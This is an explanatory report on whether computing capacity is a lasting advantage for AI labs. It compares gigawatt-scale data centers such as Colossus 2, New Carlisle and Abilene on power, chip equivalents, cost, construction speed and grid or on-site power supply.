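# Compute as a moat: gigawatt clusters and which AI labs can serve agents

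## What a compute moat is and what a gigawatt buys

A compute moat is a lasting advantage that an AI company would gain from computing capacity its competitors cannot copy or buy quickly enough to keep up. In the industry, "compute" means both the capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation they do. The idea became pressing in 2026, when the largest data centers passed one gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million US homes. Demand was also shifting toward agents, AI systems that use software tools to work through long tasks and need far more compute per user than chatbots.

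According to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, the largest known site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI rents part of the site to a competitor, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by contrast, has told its investors that computing capacity gives it a lead over its rivals.

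### From castles to chips

The word "moat" comes from investing. *Key takeaways from annual letter 2007* (Chaudhari, 2022) quotes Warren Buffett, who made the term popular, as saying that a great business needs an enduring moat "that protects excellent returns on invested capital". A strong brand can provide this protection, as can a product that customers find hard to leave. High cost alone does not, because an expensive factory keeps out small firms but not a rival that can raise the same money and build the same factory in a year.

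In the same letter, quoted in Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments*, Buffett added that a moat that "must be continuously rebuilt will eventually be no moat at all". He contrasted a medical partnership that loses its moat when its one brilliant surgeon leaves with the Mayo Clinic, which keeps its moat even though few people can name its chief executive. This standard is hard for computing capacity to meet because chips age quickly and rivals keep opening larger sites.

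Compute capacity could still be a moat, because an AI company needs it both for training, the computation that produces or improves a model, and for inference, running the finished model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and every token takes chip time. Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but an AI company that runs out of chips has to slow its customers down, charge them more or turn them away. Agentic workloads multiply the chip time per customer, because the model goes through many steps with tools and carries a long and growing context from one step to the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute split at roughly half for inference and half for research and training, so serving customers and developing the next model compete for chips.

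Capacity is also slow to add. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to reaching a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. A lab that underestimates demand may wait that long for more capacity unless it can rent chips.

### How to measure a data center

Companies describe data centers by electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically 20–50% higher. Headlines can therefore give different figures for the same site. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes, while the site's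 estimated IT power is 824 megawatts.

Power is a poor guide to computing speed, because some chips do more work per watt than others. Epoch AI therefore also measures sites in H100-equivalents, which are a site's total peak speed divided by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

A gigawatt of IT power can run about 460,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, equal in peak speed to about 1.16 million H100s, if each uses as much power as those in the first cluster at Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing described that cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 megawatts of power, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor including its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for switches and other shared equipment, which brings the cluster to 239 megawatts of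 IT power. Each processor has the peak speed of about 2.5 H100s, so Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page lists the cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents.

The unit measures peak computing speed in the number format most labs use for training. Inference often uses other formats, and its speed depends heavily on memory, so two sites with the same number of units can serve quite different numbers of users.

### The largest sites, their owners and their users

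The table follows Epoch AI's late-November ranking by IT power. The users of Colossus 2 are those on its August page.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
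| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) |

By H100-equivalents, Abilene moves up to second place and New Carlisle drops to third, although New Carlisle has a quarter more power. Abilene's chips provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* page lists Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page lists Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, which provide about 1,240.

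The order at the top is uncertain because the power figures are estimates. Epoch AI often infers IT power by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of 1.2, which is within that margin. As recently as November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. It defines a "data center" as a group of buildings, usually within about 10 kilometers of each other, whose chips may not work together as one machine.

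First place has also been easy to lose. In Epoch AI's list of record holders by H100-equivalents, the lead changed hands five times between October 2025 and May 2026, passing back and forth among New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus. No earlier holder on the list kept it for as long as ten months. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If companies finish what they are now building, Colossus 2 will be fifth by IT power, at 1,531 megawatts, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will lead with 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These projects could be delayed, but the current ranking would last only if some companies stopped building.

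AI labs often use chips that other companies own. Of the five companies that own the chips in the table, only Meta appears to be the sole user of its site. Anthropic uses the two largest sites by power but owns neither. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs* describes the roles of four companies at Abilene: Lancium owns the land, Crusoe is developing the campus, Oracle buys and operates the computers, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* page lists Microsoft as a tenant of the builder QTS, and OpenAI as a likely user of Microsoft's chips. Cloud companies own "virtually all" of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

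A ranking of labs by the compute they use therefore differs greatly from a ranking of sites. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI, which owned its Memphis sites, was probably last.

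### The price of a gigawatt

In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI applies this rate to every site, including New Carlisle, which uses a different company's chips, so the estimate doesn't measure what SpaceXAI paid. The rate consists of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It is an informed average, and Epoch AI has changed it. In November 2025 it was using $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At the current rate, Colossus 2 at its late-November size would have cost about $47 billion.

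The cost per gigawatt depends heavily on whether a company counts IT power or facility power. With overhead of 20–50%, a gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of facility power, so the same $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power becomes $25–32 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Idle time and maintenance also hold average consumption to 60–80% of capacity, although the owner still pays for all the chips. A site with one gigawatt of IT power and 30% overhead would therefore draw about 0.8 to 1 gigawatt on average.

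The yearly cost matters more for a moat than the purchase price does. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site, owned and run by a large US cloud company, costs $8.5 billion a year. To cover wear and the cost of capital, this estimate includes 24% of the $26 billion price of servers and networks, or about $6.2 billion, and 13% of the $12 billion price of the facility, or about $1.6 billion. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion, assuming 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% overhead, and 71% utilization.

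Roughly three quarters of the annual cost goes to equipment with a short life, and the total depends heavily on how long that equipment lasts. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years, and about $7 billion if they last seven. Buffett's warning applies here, because even the lab with the largest cluster has to keep buying chips on this scale to maintain its position.

### Three versions of the claim

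People who call compute a moat may mean that a lab must own a giant site, that it must have access to a lot of capacity, wherever it is, or that it must have more capacity than anyone else. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

The ownership version needs proof that one large site gives its owner something that rented, scattered capacity cannot, such as better models, cheaper tokens, or protection from a landlord who wants the chips back. It would be wrong if renters matched owners on all of these, or if owners preferred to rent out their capacity. SpaceX is moving toward renting out its own so quickly that *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) predicts it will become the world's biggest AI cloud. The 2025 usage figures are already some evidence against this version, and so is geography, at least for serving customers. Epoch AI's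 figures imply that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs about 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so a lab can answer from many smaller sites without its users noticing.

Access to a great deal of capacity is a weaker and more plausible requirement. It would gain support if labs that ran short had to ration their agents, and if paying more did not fix the shortage within months. It would lose support if a lab with few chips served agents well by using more efficient models, or if capacity stayed easy to rent at steady prices. The signs from the first half of 2026 are mixed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, which left plenty for them to bid for. But the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about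 30% during 2026, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were bidding for capacity. Even if this version is right, the moat would protect the labs that have capacity from newcomers but not from one another.

OpenAI has made the boldest claim about compute, that the lab with the most capacity wins. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports on an April 2026 memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. It described its position as "materially ahead and widening" and wrote, "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint." OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since both companies were preparing to go public, as Quartz (2026) pointed out. Other forecasters cited by Epoch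 AI expected the two labs to be even at the end of 2026, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each.

This version holds only if extra capacity brings extra customers, revenue or model quality, and the lead lasts long enough for that to happen. Anthropic's record that spring fits this version poorly, because it raised its annualized revenue from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April with the smaller fleet. Kim drew the opposite lesson from the same growth, predicting that Anthropic would run out of capacity to serve the customers it had won, and complained that Claude was already often down. Both readings can be true for a while, but the outcome depends on whether a lab in that position can find more chips before its customers leave.

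## How Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were built, and how fast rivals build

Colossus 2 went from newly cleared ground to the largest known AI data center in 21 months. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, began work there a year after Amazon began at New Carlisle and nine months after work started at Abilene, but its site has since overtaken both. That makes Memphis a good place to look for evidence that fast construction can be a moat. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think SpaceX may now build data centers faster than anyone else.

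### Which steps can overlap

A large AI site needs a building shell, a power supply and a cooling system. Crews then bring in the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) and wire them into a network. In a conventional project, the indoor work mostly waits for the roof. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to allow time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If it still sees no cooling or power equipment by then, it pushes its estimate later.

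Builders in a hurry overlap these steps. Epoch AI notes that Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, although interior work on the first building was not due to finish until September. xAI went further at Colossus 2. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers there on August 22, 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, and some racks had been in place since July. But the building had no substation or generators beside it, and xAI was still connecting the plant across the state line in Mississippi that was to supply its electricity.

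Installing chips before power is available saves time, but idle chips lose money. Wear and capital cost about 24% of a server's price each year, so a 239-megawatt cluster loses about $125 million for every month it waits for power. SpaceX now plans to install power and cooling before chips. According to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, Musk told investors in 2026 that the company would build more power and cooling than it had chips for, because chips cost far more, and would install chips as they arrived.

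### Colossus 1

xAI put Colossus 1 in an existing building that had once belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, so it did not have to build a shell. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared beside the building. The site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, 131 days after the road appeared. That is close to the 122 days xAI is famous for.

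Some accounts overstate what xAI built in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou wrote that xAI had built the cluster "from scratch", although it started with a finished building. A year later, in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) gave 122 days as the build time for 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 139 megawatts of IT power in early September 2024, 278 megawatts the following February (ten months after work began), and 340 megawatts in July 2025. xAI still built the first phase very fast, but that phase was less than half the size of today's site.

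xAI got the site running quickly partly by using air-cooled chillers, which it later removed as it built large cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell from 340 to 268 megawatts during the change, in September and October 2025.

### Colossus 2

xAI again began with an existing building. In March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis, with about 100 acres next to it. The table gives Epoch AI's record of what followed, with its latest figures and two forecasts at the end. Most of the dates are those of satellite images, so a cluster may have started up some weeks earlier.

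| Date | State of the site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster: about 110,000 GB200 chips | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster: 110,000 newer GB300 chips | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Further expansion | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
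| First quarter of 2027 | Epoch AI's forecast | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |
| Early January 2027 | Musk's forecast | about 2,500 | not given |

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen months. After six months, xAI had 200 megawatts of cooling, but the first cluster wasn't running until October, nearly eight months after land clearing began. No more capacity appeared until the spring.

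The site also missed xAI's own projection of a gigawatt of facility power within a year. In early April 2026, after 13 months, it had 490 megawatts of IT power, or at most 735 megawatts with cooling and other overhead. By mid-June it had passed a gigawatt on the same measure. A delay of one to four months is small for a project of this size, but it is a reason for some caution about the company's forecasts for 2027.

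The two forecasts in the table are far apart. Epoch AI based its forecast on the building plans and on the cooling equipment already under construction. Musk wrote on social media in early December that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language news item *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That would add 1,246 megawatts in a month, about six times the fastest pace in Epoch AI's record of the site, which was 456 megawatts in the ten weeks to mid-June.

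A doubling is less far-fetched than this comparison suggests, because several halls can start up together after months of parallel work. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) described a plan in September to install 660,000 more chips before the end of 2026. At the second cluster's 2 kilowatts of server power per chip, they would need 1.3 gigawatts, close to what a doubling would add. But Musk may have meant the equipment to power and cool chips, whether or not the chips had arrived. That equipment could double well before the site's computing does.

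### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from above

Few companies publish the running capacity of their sites, so Epoch AI estimates much of it from photographs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can see it. Analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units and multiply by the heat each one can remove. For example, the 121 chillers visible at Colossus 2 in September 2025 could support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. Epoch AI then compares the result with permits, power equipment and company statements, and converts the power into a number of chips.

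Fan speed is the main source of uncertainty in this method. A cooler removes more heat when its fans turn faster, so according to Epoch AI the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half. But its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it knew the real cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had only indirect evidence, such as a chip count.

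Colossus 2's IT power can be checked unusually well because three kinds of evidence are available. For June 2026, the cooling equipment implied about 850 megawatts, the generating equipment about 900, and the chip clusters in SpaceX's stock market filing 946. Epoch AI's figures for the two Memphis sites add up to 1,286 megawatts, and SpaceX told investors it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of that month.

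New Carlisle is harder to measure. Amazon cools it with outside air, so there are no large external coolers to count, and Epoch AI relies on filings, news reports and the look of the buildings. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, which matched the seven buildings that Epoch AI had counted as finished. Epoch AI had no such statement for the two buildings that took the site past a gigawatt of IT power. It assumed that their roofs were complete in January 2026, then added its usual five months and another four because work around the buildings was unfinished. The resulting date, October 19, 2026, is a rough estimate.

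Vehicles and heat also give clues about which buildings are finished or running. At Abilene, neatly parked cars suggested that one building was finished, while trucks and construction equipment suggested that the next was not. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, an infrared drone video from August 2026 showed about 69% of a gas plant's capacity in use and warm roof vents on four of the six halls beside it. Because the two proportions were similar, Epoch AI counted four halls as running.

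These inferences are sometimes premature. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene, and Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. It later made a larger revision to its estimate for Prometheus. In June, Epoch AI credited that site with about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, which made it the world's largest. Its *Meta Prometheus* page, updated in October, gives 419,000 for the same month. On the revised figures, Prometheus never held the record and New Carlisle led from December 2025 until about June 2026, so first place changed hands less often than the June list of record holders implies.

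### How long the rival sites took

The next table compares Colossus 2 with the three rival sites for which Epoch AI dates both the first land clearing and the first AI capacity. The last column shows the power added since then divided by the number of months to late November 2026.

| Site | Land clearing | First AI capacity | Months between | IT power, late November 2026 (MW) | MW added per month |
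|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (239 MW) | 8 | 1,246 | 76 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (398 MW) | 16 | 1,037 | 37 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (103 MW) | 16 | 824 | 51 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 (76 MW) | 42 | 676 | 45 |

By this count, xAI got its first chips running in half the time Amazon or Oracle needed, and it has since added power about one and a half times as fast as the next fastest site. The first advantage is smaller than it looks, because the count starts at land clearing, which comes earlier in a project on open farmland than in one that already has a warehouse. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives September 2024 as the start of construction at New Carlisle and reports seven buildings running seven months later. Even by Epoch AI's later date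 for those buildings, Amazon reached 398 megawatts nine months after construction began, without an existing shell, while xAI took eight months to reach 239 megawatts.

Abilene's build time also looks shorter when measured from when the walls started going up. Crusoe began to put up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operating, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI thinks the second building was not fully running until December 2025. As Cleanview's title suggests, the Stargate program as a whole has not kept up that early pace, so one fast project is weak evidence of how quickly a builder will finish its next ones.

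The 42 months at Prometheus are a misleading measure of how fast Meta builds, because Meta cleared that ground before ChatGPT existed. Its newer halls are a better test. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* describes how Meta set aside the data center design it had refined for a decade and put chips in large tents with their own power plants. City permits listed on Baxtel's *Meta* page show that work on the southern row of six tents began between April and August 2025. Four were running by the end of August 2026, at least a year later. The tents looked structurally complete in May, when the gas plant next to them was still under construction, so the tents themselves did not cause the delay.

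Microsoft's two Fairwater sites opened in much larger blocks. AJC's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that the site near Atlanta is on a 615-acre campus that the developer QTS was building, and that Microsoft was the first tenant to begin operating there. Because Microsoft moved into another company's project, the number of months from bare ground to opening would be a poor measure of its own speed. Epoch AI dates the site's first capacity to October 2025, at about 370,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than the first cluster at Colossus 2 had that month. Fairwater Wisconsin followed in April 2026 with about 450,000. The Atlanta site's capacity doubled in the eight months after it opened, while Colossus 2's quadrupled.

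By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle site probably reached a gigawatt before xAI's Colossus 2, which SemiAnalysis billed as the world's first gigawatt data center. New Carlisle had 910 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, which amounts to a gigawatt of facility power if overhead was at least 10%. Amazon took 25 months to reach a gigawatt and xAI took 13 to 16, but xAI started a year later and so reached it up to three months after Amazon. Abilene probably reached a gigawatt in the autumn of 2026, after more than two years. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* page lists that site at 369 megawatts of IT power in July 2026, about a sixth of its forecast for 2028.

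### The plan for 10 to 13 gigawatts in 2027

SpaceX wants to repeat this on a far larger scale, but its numbers for the end of 2027 measure different things. On the company's first earnings call, Musk set a target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling and said he expected about 15 after delays. He gave a lower figure for computing capacity, "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW", as New Project Media reported. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that by November SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 gigawatts. They were counting data center capacity, meaning halls that are ready for chips, and compared the total to everything Google has built since 1999.

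SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed case that the plan is feasible. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues based that case on SpaceX's record in Memphis and their own lists of suitable sites and available gas generators. Their best new evidence was a hall at Colossus 2 called MiniHard, the first that Musk's company had built on open ground. They expected it to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after its walls started to go up in March 2026. SpaceX could also keep converting existing buildings, as it did for both Colossus sites.

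Three months later, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites and said they had identified more than 9 gigawatts in total. The new locations include Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas. A hall on a former gun range in Mississippi was expected to take only about four months to build. If SpaceX can build this fast, having 3.6 gigawatts under construction with more than a year left is a reasonably good position, because a hall needed in December 2027 doesn't have to be started until that summer.

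It would still be very hard for SpaceX to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Its computing capacity grew by one gigawatt in the year to June 2026, from 0.4 to 1.4, and the company expects slightly more than 2 at the end of 2026. It would then have to add capacity eight times as fast, which means building at least 16 halls the size of MiniHard in one year. SpaceX would have to run many more projects at once, with separate crews, permits and power supplies, because building each hall faster wouldn't be enough. So far it has done this mainly around one city.

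MiniHard has probably come online more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected. The five months it expected, counted from March, would have ended in August. Epoch AI still listed all of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November and had added 300 megawatts by the end of that month. Even if all of the increase was in MiniHard, the hall was well short of 450 megawatts after eight months. Part of the gap may come from the lag in Epoch AI's updates. Another part comes from what the two groups count, since SemiAnalysis often dates a site by its building and cooling, and Epoch AI by its running chips.

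The same difference affected an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected xAI to pass Anthropic in single-cluster training capacity by the end of that month. Epoch AI's figures for October put Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts, against 398 at New Carlisle, and Colossus 2 did not take the lead in compute until the following June. SemiAnalysis was right that the site would take the lead, but about nine months early on the chips. It also sells the data behind its counts and advertises that data in both of its articles on the 2027 plan.

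The "more than 9 gigawatts" figure is less firm than the 3.6, because SemiAnalysis can identify a site before anyone has built on it. SemiAnalysis also found that Musk controlled more than 8 gigawatts of power supply, less than the planned halls would need. A shortage of money or chips could delay the plan too, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that construction in 2027 would cost $300 to $500 billion.

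Morgan Stanley analysts expect slower growth. In July 2026, Next Big Future's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* reported that the bank projected about 8 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 by 2030. The projection predates SpaceX's larger targets, but so far it fits the company's building record better than they do. Many of the halls could well be standing by the end of 2027, but to have ten gigawatts of chips running by then, SpaceX would have to repeat what it has done in Memphis at a dozen or more sites at once, and faster.

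### How many months of lead

Any lead in compute has to be measured against how fast the largest site grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview, the largest site's IT power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest site's compute about every seven. Compute grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 1 opened with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 now has about 1,180.

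SpaceXAI is four or five months ahead in compute. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents by mid-June 2026, and Abilene did so around November 1. Comparing their current sizes gives a similar lead, since Colossus 2 has 45% more compute than Abilene and the record cluster size grows by that much in about four months. The 20% lead in power over New Carlisle is uncertain and equals less than three months of growth.

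Colossus 2 may hold first place for longer than that. On Epoch AI's June list, Google's Goodnight is the next site to take the compute record, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. Colossus 2 would then have led for about 16 months, longer than any earlier holder. Musk's doubling would extend that lead by only about a month. At the site's present ratio of compute to power, 2.5 gigawatts would provide about 3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November 2027.

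Delays at rival sites are more likely to prolong the lead. The June list showed Cedar Rapids reaching 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but it was not among the five largest at the end of the month. Epoch AI also expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents in October 2026, but now expects this in the second half of 2027 or later.

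The lead also applies only to single sites. SpaceX forecasts slightly more than 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, about what OpenAI said it had across many sites a year earlier. Building fast has let SpaceX catch up at one location despite starting late, but its total capacity remains well behind. Only something close to the 2027 plan would change that. In the long run, Musk expects to use only about a tenth of SpaceX's compute to train its Grok models.

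Competitors can copy much of what xAI did. They can buy a warehouse, order racks before the cooling is ready or put up tents, and Meta already uses tents. They have found it harder to get electricity to the new halls in time. Twelve more of Meta's tents at Prometheus looked complete in August 2026 but had no power, and Epoch AI expects the gas plant for the last six to be ready only in July 2028.

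## How gigawatt sites get their power

Meta's unpowered tents are an extreme case of a common problem. A builder can put up a hall and fill it with chips in less than a year, but few places on the grid have a gigawatt to spare. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) puts Memphis's peak demand at about two gigawatts. Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 gigawatts at full load, with 20% overhead.

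A builder can wait for the utility to add lines and power plants, or generate electricity on site. xAI generated its own, which is a large part of why it finished the first phases of Colossus 2 so quickly.

### The wait for a grid connection

A company that wants a large connection applies to the local utility with a size, a location and a start date. Engineers then model the grid with the new load. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, whether the voltage would hold if the data center suddenly switched off, and whether the region has enough power plants for its hottest and coldest days. The study produces a list of equipment that must be built before the data center can switch on.

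Colossus 1 went through this process unusually fast. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, supplies Memphis through the city's own utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. TVA's board must approve any request for more than 100 megawatts of guaranteed power. Measured AI reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that the board approved 150 megawatts in November 2024 and that the first power arrived in May 2025, less than a year after xAI's request. The study called for only $1.7 million of work on an existing line, and xAI built a substation for about $35 million, which it recovers through rebates on its electricity bill. The board approved another 150 megawatts in February 2026.

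Supplying a gigawatt usually takes much more new equipment, and many applicants now want that much power. ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, was tracking about 474 gigawatts of large loads in June, about 90% of them data centers. This is more than five times the state's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). When the queue was less than half that size, Henry's *Large Load Update* reported that 80 projects wanted more than a gigawatt each and that most applicants hoped to start by the second quarter of 2028.

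Texas can't connect nearly that much by then. In March 2026, 9 gigawatts had permission to switch on and 3.9 gigawatts were running, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of the operator's slides. Many of the other projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places before choosing one. Engineers still have to study them, and each project changes the results for those behind it in the queue. ABC13 reported that a process designed for 40 to 50 projects had received 225 new requests.

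Texas decided to study large loads in groups. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) gives June 18 as the date the rules became final. They cover loads of 75 megawatts or more, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026). A group study spares engineers from redoing their work whenever one applicant drops out, but it doesn't speed up power line construction.

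Other regions are still arguing about their rules. On the same day in June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC, ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform the way they connect large users. As the law firm Foley & Lardner noted, the orders didn't change any rules themselves. The operators have since proposed these timetables:

- MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, wants a 120-day study for loads above 200 megawatts that come with new generation nearby, as Howland (2026) reported in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*.
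- PJM, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes New Carlisle and Prometheus, wants a one-year study of new loads and new power plants together. Howland (2026) described this plan in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

PJM filed its plan in November, a month after a setback. It had wanted permission to cut off large loads that did not bring matching generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

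Both timetables cover only the studies, and construction comes afterward. A one-year study alone would take almost as long as xAI took to go from clearing land at Colossus 2 to running 490 megawatts of chips.

### Gas turbines across the state line

xAI did discuss grid power for Colossus 2. It asked for 260 megawatts and talked about as much as 1.1 gigawatts, according to Measured AI, but never filed a final request. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech instead bought a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line.

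The first generators there were gas turbines on trailers. A gas turbine works much like a jet engine, but it turns a generator. A small one can travel by road and run once crews have connected the gas and the cables. On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI by letter that trailer-mounted units needed no air permit if each stayed for less than twelve months. xAI began bringing them to the site in August. In satellite images, Epoch AI saw turbines only partly connected on September 8 and apparently ready on October 19, when the first cluster was running. Less than three months after the letter, xAI was powering 239 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

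The temporary fleet reached 57 turbines by mid-May 2026 and 59 in June. xAI was also building a permanent plant on the same property. The plant's permit, issued in March 2026, allows 41 turbines totaling 1.24 gigawatts and requires pollution controls on all of them. Morales reported that the company was still building the plant in late September.

SpaceX rents much of this equipment. Measured AI describes a joint venture, 50.1% owned by the turbine company Solaris and 49.9% by xAI, that supplies up to about 900 megawatts under a seven-year contract. SpaceX also agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion.

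Even the finished plant would be too small to run Colossus 2 at full load, and it also has to supply a neighboring Mississippi building that some accounts call Colossus 3. A plant without grid backup also needs spare turbines for breakdowns. SpaceX therefore has to keep temporary turbines, add permanent ones or buy power from the grid.

### Why training makes power draw swing

AI training is particularly hard for an isolated power plant to supply. In a large training run, each chip works on its share of a calculation, then waits while the chips exchange results. It draws close to full power while calculating and much less while waiting. Because the chips work in step, these dips coincide across the whole cluster. Measured AI quotes Musk as describing shifts of 10 to 20 megawatts several times per second. Inference tends to draw power more steadily because users send requests at different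 times.

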